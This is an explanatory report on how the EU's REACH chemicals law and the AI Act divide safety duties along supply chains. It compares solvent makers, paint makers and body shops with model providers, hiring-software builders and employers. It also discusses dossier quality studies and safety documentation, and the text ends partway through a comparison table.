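# Splitting safety duties between AI model providers and the firms that build on them: what the EU chemicals law REACH shows

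## The two supply chains and who is who in each

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemical safety. It entered into force in 2007, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *REACH (regulatory framework for chemicals)*, and divides responsibility for chemical safety among the companies that make, import and use chemicals. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides comparable responsibilities among the companies that develop AI models, the companies that build products on those models and the organisations that use the products. Some of the AI Act's duties do not yet apply, but companies and inspectors have worked with REACH for almost two decades, so there is a record of what happens when a legislature splits safety duties along a supply chain.

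### A solvent and a language model

A chemical company makes a solvent and sells it in drums to a paint maker, which blends it with pigment and resin into a car lacquer. A body shop buys the lacquer and sprays it onto repaired doors. The chemical company has laboratory data on the temperature at which the vapour ignites and on whether it harms the liver, but it has probably never seen the body shop. Unless somebody passes the information up the chain, it does not know whether the painter works in a ventilated booth or a closed garage, or for how long each day. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which receives companies' registrations under REACH, says in its *Guidance for downstream users* (2014) that the companies that register a substance may know little about its use further down the chain, and that their safety advice will fit only if customers tell them how they use it.

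In one AI supply chain, a developer trains a language model and sells access to a software firm, which builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An employer buys the tool and uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The developer knows how it trained the model and which failures it found in testing. The software firm knows what instructions it gave the model. The employer knows which jobs are open, who applies for them, and whether the recruiter reads past the top ten names.

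Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe this split for firms that modify somebody else's model. Such a firm may lack the access or information it needs to find the risks it has created, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. The problem is worse in longer supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" from earlier research for the point beyond which a company cannot see, which is usually just past the firms it has contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that rules that bind only the user of an AI system will probably fail, because the user needs knowledge that its suppliers hold.

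In both chains, the supplier knows more about the hazard and the customer knows more about the use. This distinction is clearer for solvents than for AI models. A solvent is equally toxic in the drum and in the spray booth, and only the amount people breathe varies. But if a hiring tool marks down older applicants, the fault may lie in the model, the software firm's instructions, the employer's criteria, or a combination that none of the companies tested.

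### Why the EU moved the burden of proof

Before REACH, EU law sorted chemicals by date. A substance on the market in September 1981 counted as "existing" and anything later as "new". Companies had to test a new substance before they sold more than 10 kilograms of it. Existing substances, which made up over 99 per cent of the volume on the market, were exempt from those requirements. The white paper that proposed REACH, the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), puts the number of existing substances in 1981 at 100,106. By 2001 companies were still selling an estimated 30,000 in volumes above one tonne, and national authorities had selected about 140 of these for full risk assessment.

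The backlog arose because authorities could demand further tests from industry only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which they could hardly ever do without test results. The European Commission also found that the rules for new substances had held back innovation, including the development of safer chemicals. Its examples of the harm caused by ignorance of chemicals' risks included asbestos and benzene, which governments banned or controlled only after the harm had occurred.

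The white paper also faulted the old law for requiring information from manufacturers and importers but not from the businesses that used their chemicals. Authorities therefore knew little about where a substance went after its first sale, or how much of it people came into contact with.

REACH addressed both faults. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) places responsibility for managing risks on the companies that make, import, sell or use a substance. The duty to assess those risks falls mainly on manufacturers and importers, and only above a certain volume, so that they can bear the burden. Businesses further down the supply chain must take the precautions that follow from the assessment and pass the advice on. To share the burden fairly, a manufacturer must also assess the uses that its customers ask it to cover.

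REACH moved the duty to produce safety evidence from authorities to companies, which ECHA describes by saying that REACH "reversed the burden of proof". The phrase can mislead, because a company that has registered a substance may sell it before any authority declares it safe, and a later restriction must still be based on a risk assessment.

According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the AI Act was originally designed around AI systems used in particular contexts, with the providers of those systems as the main accountable parties. Large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still before the legislature, and lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for them. Chemicals law developed in the opposite direction, starting with substances and later extending to their uses.

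### Roles under REACH

A manufacturer produces a substance or extracts it from nature within the EU, and an importer brings one in from outside. Either must register the substance with ECHA if the quantity exceeds one tonne a year, and is then called a registrant. Between 2010 and 2018, ECHA phased in registration for chemicals already on the market.

A downstream user is any other business in the EU that uses a substance in its industrial or professional work. "Use" covers almost anything a business can do with a chemical, including mixing it, storing it, and pouring it from one container into another. Under the guidance, the paint maker is a formulator because it makes and sells mixtures. The body shop is best described as a professional end-user, since ECHA's *Downstream users*, a leaflet for companies, lists painting as an example of professional use. Size makes no difference, so a painter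 who works alone has the same role.

Distributors store and sell chemicals without otherwise handling them. They have duties of their own but are not downstream users, and the same is true of retailers and of firms that put their own brand on somebody else's product. However, even mixing paint for customers at the counter makes a shop a downstream user.

Consumers, such as the owner of the repaired car, have no duties under REACH. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the duty to register normally falls on the company that imports its product. The manufacturer can instead appoint an "only representative" in the EU to take over that duty, and its EU customers then count as downstream users.

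For the comparison with AI, it matters that roles attach to each substance and not to the company as a whole. A paint maker that buys its solvent in Germany and imports its pigment from Japan is a downstream user of the solvent and an importer of the pigment. It also matters that a customer can take on the supplier's role. A customer that dissolves a substance in water is still a user, but it becomes a manufacturer if it reacts an acid with a base to make and sell a new substance.

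### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems (quoted in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7*, 2024). Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb, reported in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under this rule, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or audio and its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it.

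The model provider is the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers based inside or outside the EU. Every model provider has documentation duties, with some relief for open-source models, and must give the firms that build on its model the information they need for their own compliance.

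An application builder turns a model into an AI system and decides what the system is for. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls these firms integrators and gives the example of a software company that builds a model into a tool for screening job applicants. Legally, the builder is a provider of the system, not of the model. If the system is high-risk, meaning the AI Act lists its area of use as sensitive, the builder must manage its risks, write technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment.

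Recruitment is such an area, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The classification depends on the tool's purpose, whichever model it uses. Mayer Brown explains that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, while one that flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not. A software firm could build both tools on the same model, and the model's developer could not tell from the model itself which one it was supplying.

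A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work, as the employer does here. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. Teichmann places one more actor, the fine-tuner, between the model provider and the builder. The fine-tuner trains an existing model further and may thereby become the provider of a new model.

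The duties do not start together. In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). With the dates that Mayer Brown gives for the amended Act, the position is this:

| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| Model providers' duties | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines | 2 August 2026 |
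| Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components of products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the Commission can therefore fine the developer in the hiring example, while the software firm and the employer have another year before the high-risk rules apply to them. Even then, the rules will generally cover a tool already in service only if its design changes significantly after that date. REACH links the two ends of the chain more closely, because a downstream user's main deadline starts when it receives a safety data sheet, the standard hazard document, for a registered substance. It then has twelve months to put the safety measures in place.

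### Matching the roles

The table pairs each role under REACH with its nearest counterpart in the AI Act. Neither law refers to the other, so the pairing is an inference from the definitions.

| In the examples | REACH | AI Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent maker; model developer | Manufacturer | Model provider | Fair. One company is often both model provider and application builder |
| Company that brings a foreign solvent into the EU | Importer | None for models | Poor. A foreign model provider carries the duties itself |
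| Paint maker; hiring-software firm | Downstream user (formulator) | Application builder | Poor for high-risk systems, where the builder has a provider's full duties |
| Body shop; employer | Downstream user (end-user) | Deployer | Good |
| Paint wholesaler; software reseller | Distributor | Distributor of AI systems | Fair. Rebranding leaves a paint seller a distributor, but can make a reseller the provider of a high-risk system |
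| Car owner; private chatbot user | Consumer, no duties | Private user, no duties | Good |
| Company that reacts a chemical into a new one; fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the new substance | Possibly provider of a new model | Uncertain. Chemistry gives a clearer test of what is new |

The two chains differ most in the middle. Under REACH, the registrant at the top of the chain does the main assessment, and the paint maker relies on it unless its own use falls outside what the registrant assessed. The hiring-software firm can use the model provider's documentation, but it must still fully assess its own system, as a manufacturer would. A conclusion that holds for paint makers may therefore not hold for application builders, who have more to do and may need far more from their supplier to do it.

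Companies that hold several roles at once raise a different difficulty. Mayer Brown observes that this is common under the AI Act. OpenAI, for example, develops its own models and sells ChatGPT, which runs on them. REACH calls a registrant's use of its own substance the "registrant's own use", and the registrant must assess it along with its customers' uses. A company that is both model provider and application builder already has the information about hazard and use, which should help. But a paint maker that finds its supplier's safety advice unworkable can complain as an outsider with its own interests, and a product team inside a model developer lacks that independence. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that the AI Act's duties may apply at both the model level and the system level, so a company with both roles owes both sets of duties.

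### Earlier comparisons between chemicals and AI

The few writers who have compared AI regulation with chemicals law have drawn on different parts of that law. Dodds (2020) wrote the earliest comparison, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post presented as a thought experiment. Dodds started from two features of REACH. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company must supply safety information before it may sell a substance. Companies that register the same substance also share test results and costs, chiefly to spare laboratory animals. Applied to AI, these features would mean that companies register systems for defined applications such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods, and pool data where their needs overlap.

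Dodds listed several weaknesses in the idea of sharing data, including that much AI data raises privacy problems that chemical test data do not, and that few applications may have data needs similar enough to make sharing worthwhile. Data sharing under REACH is mostly between registrants of the same substance, who are at the same level of the supply chain. Dodds left out downstream users and so did not address what a supplier and its customer owe each other.

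*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH as one precedent among several for a government register of advanced AI models, alongside American registers of drugs, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It notes that REACH demands more safety data than the American drug and food registers and covers the whole supply chain. The paper's own proposal is much lighter. Developers would report information that mostly exists already, with no licence and no mandatory safety standard. Businesses that use an advanced model would also have to verify that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered developer would lose sales as well as risk a fine.

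Williams and colleagues weigh the policy options for firms that modify models, and the question of suppliers and customers is central to their article. In an appendix, they draw lessons from medicines, aviation, and chemicals and food, but do not discuss REACH. Their chemicals example is the EU's law on explosives precursors, which requires a seller of ammonium nitrate to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Their food examples are the American rule that makers of certain additives must print directions for safe use on the label, and the European rule that every food business must record whom it bought from and sold to. They suggest an AI equivalent for each of these rules. Model developers could vet the firms that want to make significant modifications, publish safe operating limits, and rely on modifiers to keep records that lead back to the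 original model.

These examples are worth borrowing from, and the precursor rules suit deliberate misuse better than anything in REACH. But in the first two examples the supplier has most of the duties, and the food records mainly help trace a problem after it has occurred. REACH also gives the customer a say before anything goes wrong. For example, a paint maker may tell the solvent maker in writing how it uses the solvent and ask for an assessment that covers that use.

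## What the supplier must assess before selling

A solvent maker needs data on its solvent before it can advise a paint maker. Article 5 of REACH, the "no data, no market" rule, bars it from making or selling a tonne or more a year until it has registered the solvent. The registration dossier describes the substance, its hazards and its uses, and how much data it must contain depends mainly on tonnage.

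### Registration by the tonne

According to reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*, a company that reaches a new band must meet the requirements of that band's annex as well as those of the earlier ones. The examples of tests below come from the requests in ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014).

| Tonnes a year, per company | Annex | Examples of what the band adds |
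|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical and chemical properties; basic toxicity data for many substances |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | Tests for chromosome damage in mammalian cells; screening for harm to reproduction; a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day toxicity study; study of harm to the unborn; long-term effects on fish and other aquatic animals |
| 1,000 and over | X | Study of harm to the unborn in rabbits; long-term effects on animals that live in sediment |

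REACH counts tonnage per company. If ten importers each brought in nine tonnes of the same solvent, customers would be using 90 tonnes, but none of the importers would have to write a chemical safety report.

At 100 tonnes or more, a company that lacks one of the longer studies submits a testing proposal, which ECHA must approve before the work starts. This is chiefly to avoid needless animal tests. In 2013 ECHA decided 111 such cases. It accepted the proposed tests in 71, changed at least one test in 37 and rejected the proposal in three. Sales can continue in the meantime, so a company may be selling thousands of tonnes of a substance before its long-term tests have begun.

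Companies may also replace or omit a test, but ECHA expects a reasoned case each time. They can use results from a chemically similar substance ("read-across"), use a computer model that predicts toxicity from molecular structure, combine several weaker studies, or argue that nobody will be exposed. ECHA warned registrants in its 2013 report that "just providing a number from an unspecified model will not do".

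Companies that register the same substance normally submit the hazard data together. A lead registrant files the shared part, and each member adds its own details. Some companies file alone. ECHA looked for solo dossiers that replaced important tests with arguments even though the joint dossier contained reliable data. It took decisions in 24 such cases, after which 17 registrants joined the joint submission and seven improved their own dossiers. However, a mistake in the shared data affects every member. Model developers have no real equivalent to joint registration because each company's language model is different, whereas a solvent is the same molecule whoever makes it.

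ECHA checks each incoming dossier for completeness, mostly by computer. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), staff checked 31 per cent of dossiers by hand in 2025, and the agency issued about 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones. A positive decision means the company has filled in the required parts and paid the fee. Later checks, which cover only some dossiers, assess whether the science is sound.

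### The chemical safety report and the risk ratio

The chemical safety report starts at 10 tonnes a year, as a consultancy's guide, EcoMundo's *Understanding the REACH regulation n°1907/2006 on chemical substances*, sets out. Annex I of the European Union's regulation prescribes the steps. The registrant works out how much of the substance people and the environment can take without harm. If the substance is hazardous, the registrant then estimates exposure for each use and compares the two figures. The result is the risk characterisation ratio:

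*risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ no-effect level*

A use counts as safe if its risk characterisation ratio, the estimated exposure divided by the no-effect level, is below 1. If the ratio is above 1, the registrant must improve its data, tighten the conditions of use or stop supporting the use.

Suppose rats breathe the solvent for 90 days and show no harm at 500 milligrams per cubic metre of air, a figure already adjusted for the length of a working day and how heavily people breathe at work. To get a no-effect level for humans, the registrant divides this figure by safety factors. The usual defaults in ECHA's guidance would be 2.5 for remaining differences between rats and people, 5 for differences among workers, and 2 because a 90-day test is being used to estimate the effects of exposure over a working lifetime. Multiplied together, these make 25, so the no-effect level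 is 500 ÷ 25 = 20 milligrams per cubic metre.

The registrant next estimates how much solvent a painter breathes in, and adds a ratio for skin exposure, which is 0.2 in this example. All the figures are invented.

| Conditions | Solvent breathed in (mg/m³) | Ratio for air | Ratio with skin added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated spray booth | 12 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Closed garage | 90 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Closed garage, with a mask that stops nine-tenths of the vapour | 9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

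The registrant can therefore support spraying in a booth, or in a garage with the right mask. It writes those conditions into an exposure scenario, which goes to customers with the safety data sheet.

These figures are less precise than they look, because doubling any one of the three factors would halve the no-effect level to 10 and push the booth's ratio for air to 1.2. ECHA therefore tells registrants to justify any departure from the default factors with arguments specific to the substance, and to use exposure models only for situations the models cover. For some substances, including many that cause cancer by damaging DNA, toxicologists cannot identify a harmless dose. Annex I then requires a qualitative assessment of how likely the conditions of use are to prevent harm.

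The ratio is still useful. To calculate it, the supplier must express hazard and exposure in the same unit, and a customer or inspector who doubts the result can ask which number is wrong.

### What a model provider must assess

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires model providers to write, and keep up to date, technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, what the evaluations found, which tasks the model is intended for, and what kinds of AI system others can build with it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, can ask to see this documentation. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The REACH annexes list the tests required for each band, but Article 53 does not list required tests or set results that a model must reach, so a provider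 that has run few tests has less to document.

The heavier duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the 10<sup>23</sup> in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Above the higher line, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

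- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the provider works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand, and may go ahead only if it judges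 the risk acceptable. The provider must send the AI Office a report on all this.

The sequence is close to that of a chemical safety report. The Code also has something like read-across, since it relaxes some evaluation duties if the provider can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The German studies of REACH dossiers described below suggest that the AI Office should read such arguments closely, because registrants relied on substitutes for standard tests far more often than on the tests themselves.

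### Unforeseen uses and safe levels

A solvent maker can estimate exposure in body shops without visiting every one. ECHA's guidance sorts uses into standard process categories, with separate ones for industrial spraying and for spraying by tradespeople, and registrants enter these into software that estimates typical exposure. The method works because solvents are used in a limited number of ways. If a customer uses the solvent in a new way, the registrant's assessment does not cover that use, and the duty to assess it can pass to the customer.

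No comparable catalogue exists for language models. The AI Act's list of sensitive areas is too coarse to serve as one, because a developer that knows its customer works in recruitment still cannot calculate how many older applicants a ranking tool will wrongly reject. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) makes the related argument that much of the risk from AI agents, which act with some autonomy across changing tasks, moves to choices made at deployment.

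A developer can test a model's capabilities in advance. It can find out whether the model is able to write working attack code without knowing who will ask for it, much as a toxicologist can measure whether a chemical damages the liver without knowing who will handle it. The model provider's assessment under Article 55 is therefore closer to the hazard half of a chemical safety report than to the whole report. It also leaves out most everyday harm. Unfair hiring, for example, is not among the Code's four named risks, although signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, Articles 53 and 55 do not require its developer to test for unfair hiring.

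The Code's risk tiers are its nearest equivalent to a no-effect level. Signatories define the tiers in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do, and must leave a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. Like the factor of 25 in the solvent example, the margin allows for differences between test results and what happens in real use.

But the similarity is limited, and better measurement may not change that. A no-effect level is a dose, and most poisons are harmless in small enough amounts. When a model helps someone who wants to make a weapon, one successful use may be enough to cause the harm, and that person will be looking for ways around the safeguards. This risk is closer to that of a carcinogen with no safe dose, for which REACH does not use the ratio. Biased ranking is a better candidate for a numerical limit, because it is possible to count how often a tool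 rejects equally qualified people of different ages. Society would still have to choose how large a gap is acceptable, and the application builder is better placed than the model provider to measure the gap.

Under REACH, registrants derive their own no-effect levels, but ECHA publishes the method and default factors, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. Under the Code, each signatory chooses its own tiers and explains them to the AI Office, so two developers could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions without either having made a mistake.

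### Tonnage and training compute

Both laws use a quantity that companies know before anyone has measured the risk. Tonnage appears in sales and customs records, and a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Both are easier to establish than a direct measure of danger would be.

However, tonnage and training compute relate to different parts of the risk. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, since more tonnes usually mean more people in contact with the substance, but it does not measure how hazardous the substance is. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability, and so to its hazard, but not to how many people use it.

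Critics object to both. *Demand #2* (2023), a paper by the environmental law group ClientEarth, calls tonnage an unfit trigger for data requirements and suggests that perhaps 500 of some 26,000 registered substances have been properly studied. Meyers and colleagues expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as developers get more out of smaller models, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the outcome, were among the organisations that supported the project, though the paper attributes its views to its authors alone. The objection is still technically sound, because a distilled model can gain from the larger model abilities that its own training would have been too small to produce.

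Lawmakers partly addressed this by also considering hazard under REACH and exposure under the AI Act. REACH required earlier registration for some hazardous substances. ECHA's *What does 5% mean?* explains that the 2010 deadline applied to substances above 1,000 tonnes, but also to those that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm from a single tonne. REACH also reduces the data required for some substances in the lowest tonnage band. According to reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*, those that do not meet certain hazard and use criteria need only physical and chemical data. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk. One of the factors it weighs is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which, like tonnage, is a measure of exposure.

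Under REACH, a solvent maker whose output grows from 900 to 1,100 tonnes must add a few studies to those it has already done. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes on all the duties in Article 55 at once, while one that uses slightly less has none of them unless the Commission intervenes. A developer near the threshold therefore has more to gain from staying below it than the solvent maker has from staying below its own.

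Tonnage can also fall. ECHA announced in *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) that a registrant could drop to a lower band even after receiving a draft demand for data, if it proved its volumes for the previous calendar year. Once ECHA has issued the final decision, it no longer takes a drop into account. The compute used to train a model cannot shrink afterwards, although the developer can release a smaller model instead.

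### How good the dossiers turned out to be

Two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the Environment Agency (UBA), wanted to know how well registrants had met the data requirements. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) screened 2,053 dossiers in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes for eight kinds of information, such as harm to reproduction and toxicity to wildlife. They then checked the arguments that companies gave instead of tests in 500 randomly chosen dossiers.

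On average, 45 per cent of the entries met the requirements, 24 per cent did not, and the researchers could not decide on 31 per cent. For toxicity to wildlife, 46 per cent of entries failed. For harm to reproduction, only 9 per cent failed, but 76 per cent remained undecided, so the true failure rate could be much higher. Accepted standard tests supported only about 12 per cent of all the entries screened, while 57 per cent relied on a substitute or a reason for not testing. The researchers checked whether such arguments met the formal rules but mostly did not assess their scientific quality, so some entries that passed might fail a deeper check.

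An entry is all the information in one dossier on one of the eight subjects. Although 24 per cent of entries were faulty, the share of dossiers with a fault could therefore be much higher. It was at least 46 per cent, because that many dossiers failed on wildlife alone. If faults were independent across the eight subjects, about nine in ten dossiers would have at least one, but faults probably cluster in the worst dossiers.

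The results for the highest-tonnage substances were worse. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,814 dossiers at 1,000 tonnes and above, and BfR summarises the outcome as roughly a third compliant, a third missing important data and a third undecided. Some reports misstated the unit. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* changed the 32 per cent of entries that failed to 32 per cent of chemicals.

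ECHA's own checks produced a higher figure. By the end of 2013 it had checked 1,130 of the 19,772 registrations that companies had filed for the 2010 deadline, and 69 per cent of those checked fell short, according to its announcement *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. This figure counts dossiers, and a single fault is enough for a dossier to fail. ECHA counts 809 of the checks as targeted at particular parts of a dossier and 321 as overall checks. Geert Dancet, then the agency's executive director, said the high failure rate was no surprise because software had picked out the dossiers with the most apparent shortcomings.

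Targeting is only a partly convincing explanation for the bad result, because ECHA reported that 70 per cent of the 175 dossiers it had chosen at random since 2009 also fell short. Random dossiers received a fuller check, which gives more chances to find a fault, and the agency cautioned that its checks as a whole were not a representative sample. Still, the random group is the best evidence of what an ordinary dossier looked like at the time.

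| Evidence | Sample | What was counted | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues, 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 500 dossiers drawn at random | Entries on one subject | 24%, with 31% undecided |
| Oertel and colleagues, 1,000 tonnes and above | 1,814 dossiers | Entries on one subject | About a third, with a third undecided |
| ECHA, 2010 deadline | 1,130 dossiers, mostly targeted | Dossiers with any fault found | 69% |
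| ECHA, random selection since 2009 | 175 dossiers | Dossiers with any fault found | 70% |

The faults were often basic. The main ones were unclear information about the substance's identity, weak reasons for omitting studies, and gaps in the chemical safety report. ECHA cannot properly judge a substance's hazards without knowing what the substance is. An AI regulator could face the same problem if a developer keeps changing a model under one name, because test results for one version may not hold for a later one.

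Most companies supplied the missing information once ECHA demanded it. In slides on its first ten years of dossier evaluation, ECHA reported that 1,235 of 1,442 concluded cases had ended with compliant information. But it checked few dossiers. The law originally required it to check only 5 per cent in each band, and the European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum to 20 per cent. According to Food Packaging Forum, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, wanted harsher measures that would end automatic registration for deficient dossiers and immediately withdraw registrations already granted to them.

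Coverage has since grown to 23 per cent of all registrations between 2009 and 2024, and 34 per cent of those at 100 tonnes or more, according to a law firm's summary, Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. In 2025, ECHA concluded 190 compliance checks against a target of 200, and blamed staffing changes and computer problems for missed targets. It also issued 208 final decisions, but many arose from checks in earlier years, so dividing decisions by checks does not give a failure rate. Over the five years to 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), the agency demanded 6,693 pieces of information in 1,198 decisions, an average of between five and six per decision. The agency still lists data quality and late updates among the law's main problems,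 according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). None of these figures comes from a fresh random sample, so they cannot show whether the ordinary dossier has improved since 2013.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, responded to the German findings with a statement in October 2018 and, the following year, an action plan under which member companies re-examine their dossiers. The companies' best defence comes from BfR itself. REACH obliges them to avoid animal tests where they can, so a missing test is not in itself a breach, and BfR warned against concluding that all the dossiers in question were incomplete. This defence applies where a company argued well for a substitute for a test, but not to the entries that failed because the argument was missing or inadequate.

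Far fewer companies train large models than register chemicals, so the AI Office, unlike ECHA, could read every systemic-risk report instead of a sample. It is worse placed than ECHA to check smaller models, because ECHA holds every dossier in a database and can search them all for suspicious gaps, while model providers hand over their Article 53 documentation only when the AI Office asks for it.

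## The safety information sent to customers

The registration dossier goes to ECHA. A paint maker that buys the solvent needs a shorter, more practical document, so Article 31 of REACH requires the supplier to send it a safety data sheet.

### The sheet, its annex and its updates

A supplier must provide a sheet for any hazardous substance or mixture, any substance that persists and builds up in the environment, and any substance on the EU's list of substances of very high concern. The sheet is free and must be in the language of the customer's country. Its 16 fixed sections cover subjects including hazards, first aid, storage, transport and disposal. Section 8, on exposure limits, ventilation, gloves and masks, is the most useful for a body shop.

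In section 1, the supplier lists the uses it has identified for the product and any it advises against, with reasons. The list of uses advised against need not be complete, so a customer cannot assume that a use is safe just because the supplier has not warned against it.

A registrant that had to write a chemical safety report must attach the relevant exposure scenarios to its safety data sheet, which is then called an extended safety data sheet.

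The supplier must update the sheet without delay when it learns something new about the hazards or the necessary precautions, or when the EU restricts the substance or decides on an application to use it. It must send the new version to every customer it has supplied in the past 12 months. A body shop that bought its last tin 13 months ago has no right to the update, even if it is still using that tin.

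### One exposure scenario, line by line

The scenario below continues the solvent example, again with invented figures. It goes first to the paint maker, which must include the relevant conditions in the documents for its lacquer.

| Line | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Spray painting of vehicles by professionals | Lets the customer recognise its own use |
| Use code | Spraying outside industrial settings | Refers to ECHA's standard list of processes |
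| Form and strength | Liquid; at most 50% solvent in the lacquer | A stronger lacquer would give off more vapour |
| Duration | Up to 8 hours a day | The no-effect level assumes a normal working day |
| Place | Ventilated spray booth, or closed garage with a mask | The registrant calculated each separately |
| Gloves | Butyl rubber, 0.5 mm thick, resist the solvent for 8 hours | Limits contact with the skin |
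| Mask (garage only) | Organic vapour filter that stops nine-tenths of the vapour | Brings the painter's exposure down from 90 to 9 mg/m³ |
| Environment | No residues in the drain | Covers harm outside the workshop |
| Result | Risk ratio 0.8 in the booth, 0.65 in the garage with a mask | Shows that both are below 1, and by how much |
| Checking | Which conditions the customer may vary, and how to recalculate | Helps a customer whose workshop differs slightly |

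The entries depend on one another. The ratio of 0.8 holds only for a lacquer of the stated strength, sprayed in a booth by someone wearing the stated gloves.

The entries must also be specific. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) includes the criteria that inspectors used in a Europe-wide round of inspections. "Wear suitable gloves" would not meet these criteria, because inspectors looked for the gloves' material, thickness and breakthrough time (how long a chemical takes to seep through). They also looked for the type of mask filter and for limits on concentration and on the length and frequency of a task.

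### What application builders receive

The closest equivalent in the AI Act is Article 53(1)(b), which requires a model provider to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The exemption for open-source models applies here too.

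Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is intended for, and the kinds of AI system that can use it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and the means of distribution;
- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats, including their maximum size;
- the tools, software and infrastructure a builder needs to integrate the model;
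- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected it.

Most of this helps a software firm get the model running. The hiring-software firm can find out how long a CV the model can read. But Annex XII does not list test results as a required item, so the firm may not find out how the model performed on CVs or on anything else. The firm could argue that it cannot have a "good understanding" of the model's limitations without test results, but it could not cite a specific item in the annex.

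The Code of Practice turns these requirements into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or application builders, so builders see only part of what the provider records. Signatories also commit to answering builders' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

Many companies also publish other documents. A model card summarizes a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. A system card is usually longer, sometimes over a hundred pages, and also covers the safeguards around the model. Usage policies list what customers may not do. They resemble the list of uses advised against in a safety data sheet but have more force, because they are part of the contract and a provider can end the access of a customer that breaks them.

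The AI Act requires something closer to an exposure scenario one step further down the chain, where the builder of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for use (Article 13). The table compares the fields of an exposure scenario with the required contents of both AI documents. The pairing is an inference from the legal texts.

| Exposure scenario | Model provider to builder (Annex XII) | Builder to deployer (Article 13, high-risk only) |
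|---|---|---|
| Name of the use | Intended tasks and types of system | Intended purpose |
| Form and strength | Input formats and maximum size, as technical limits | Specifications for input data, where appropriate |
| Duration and frequency | None | None |
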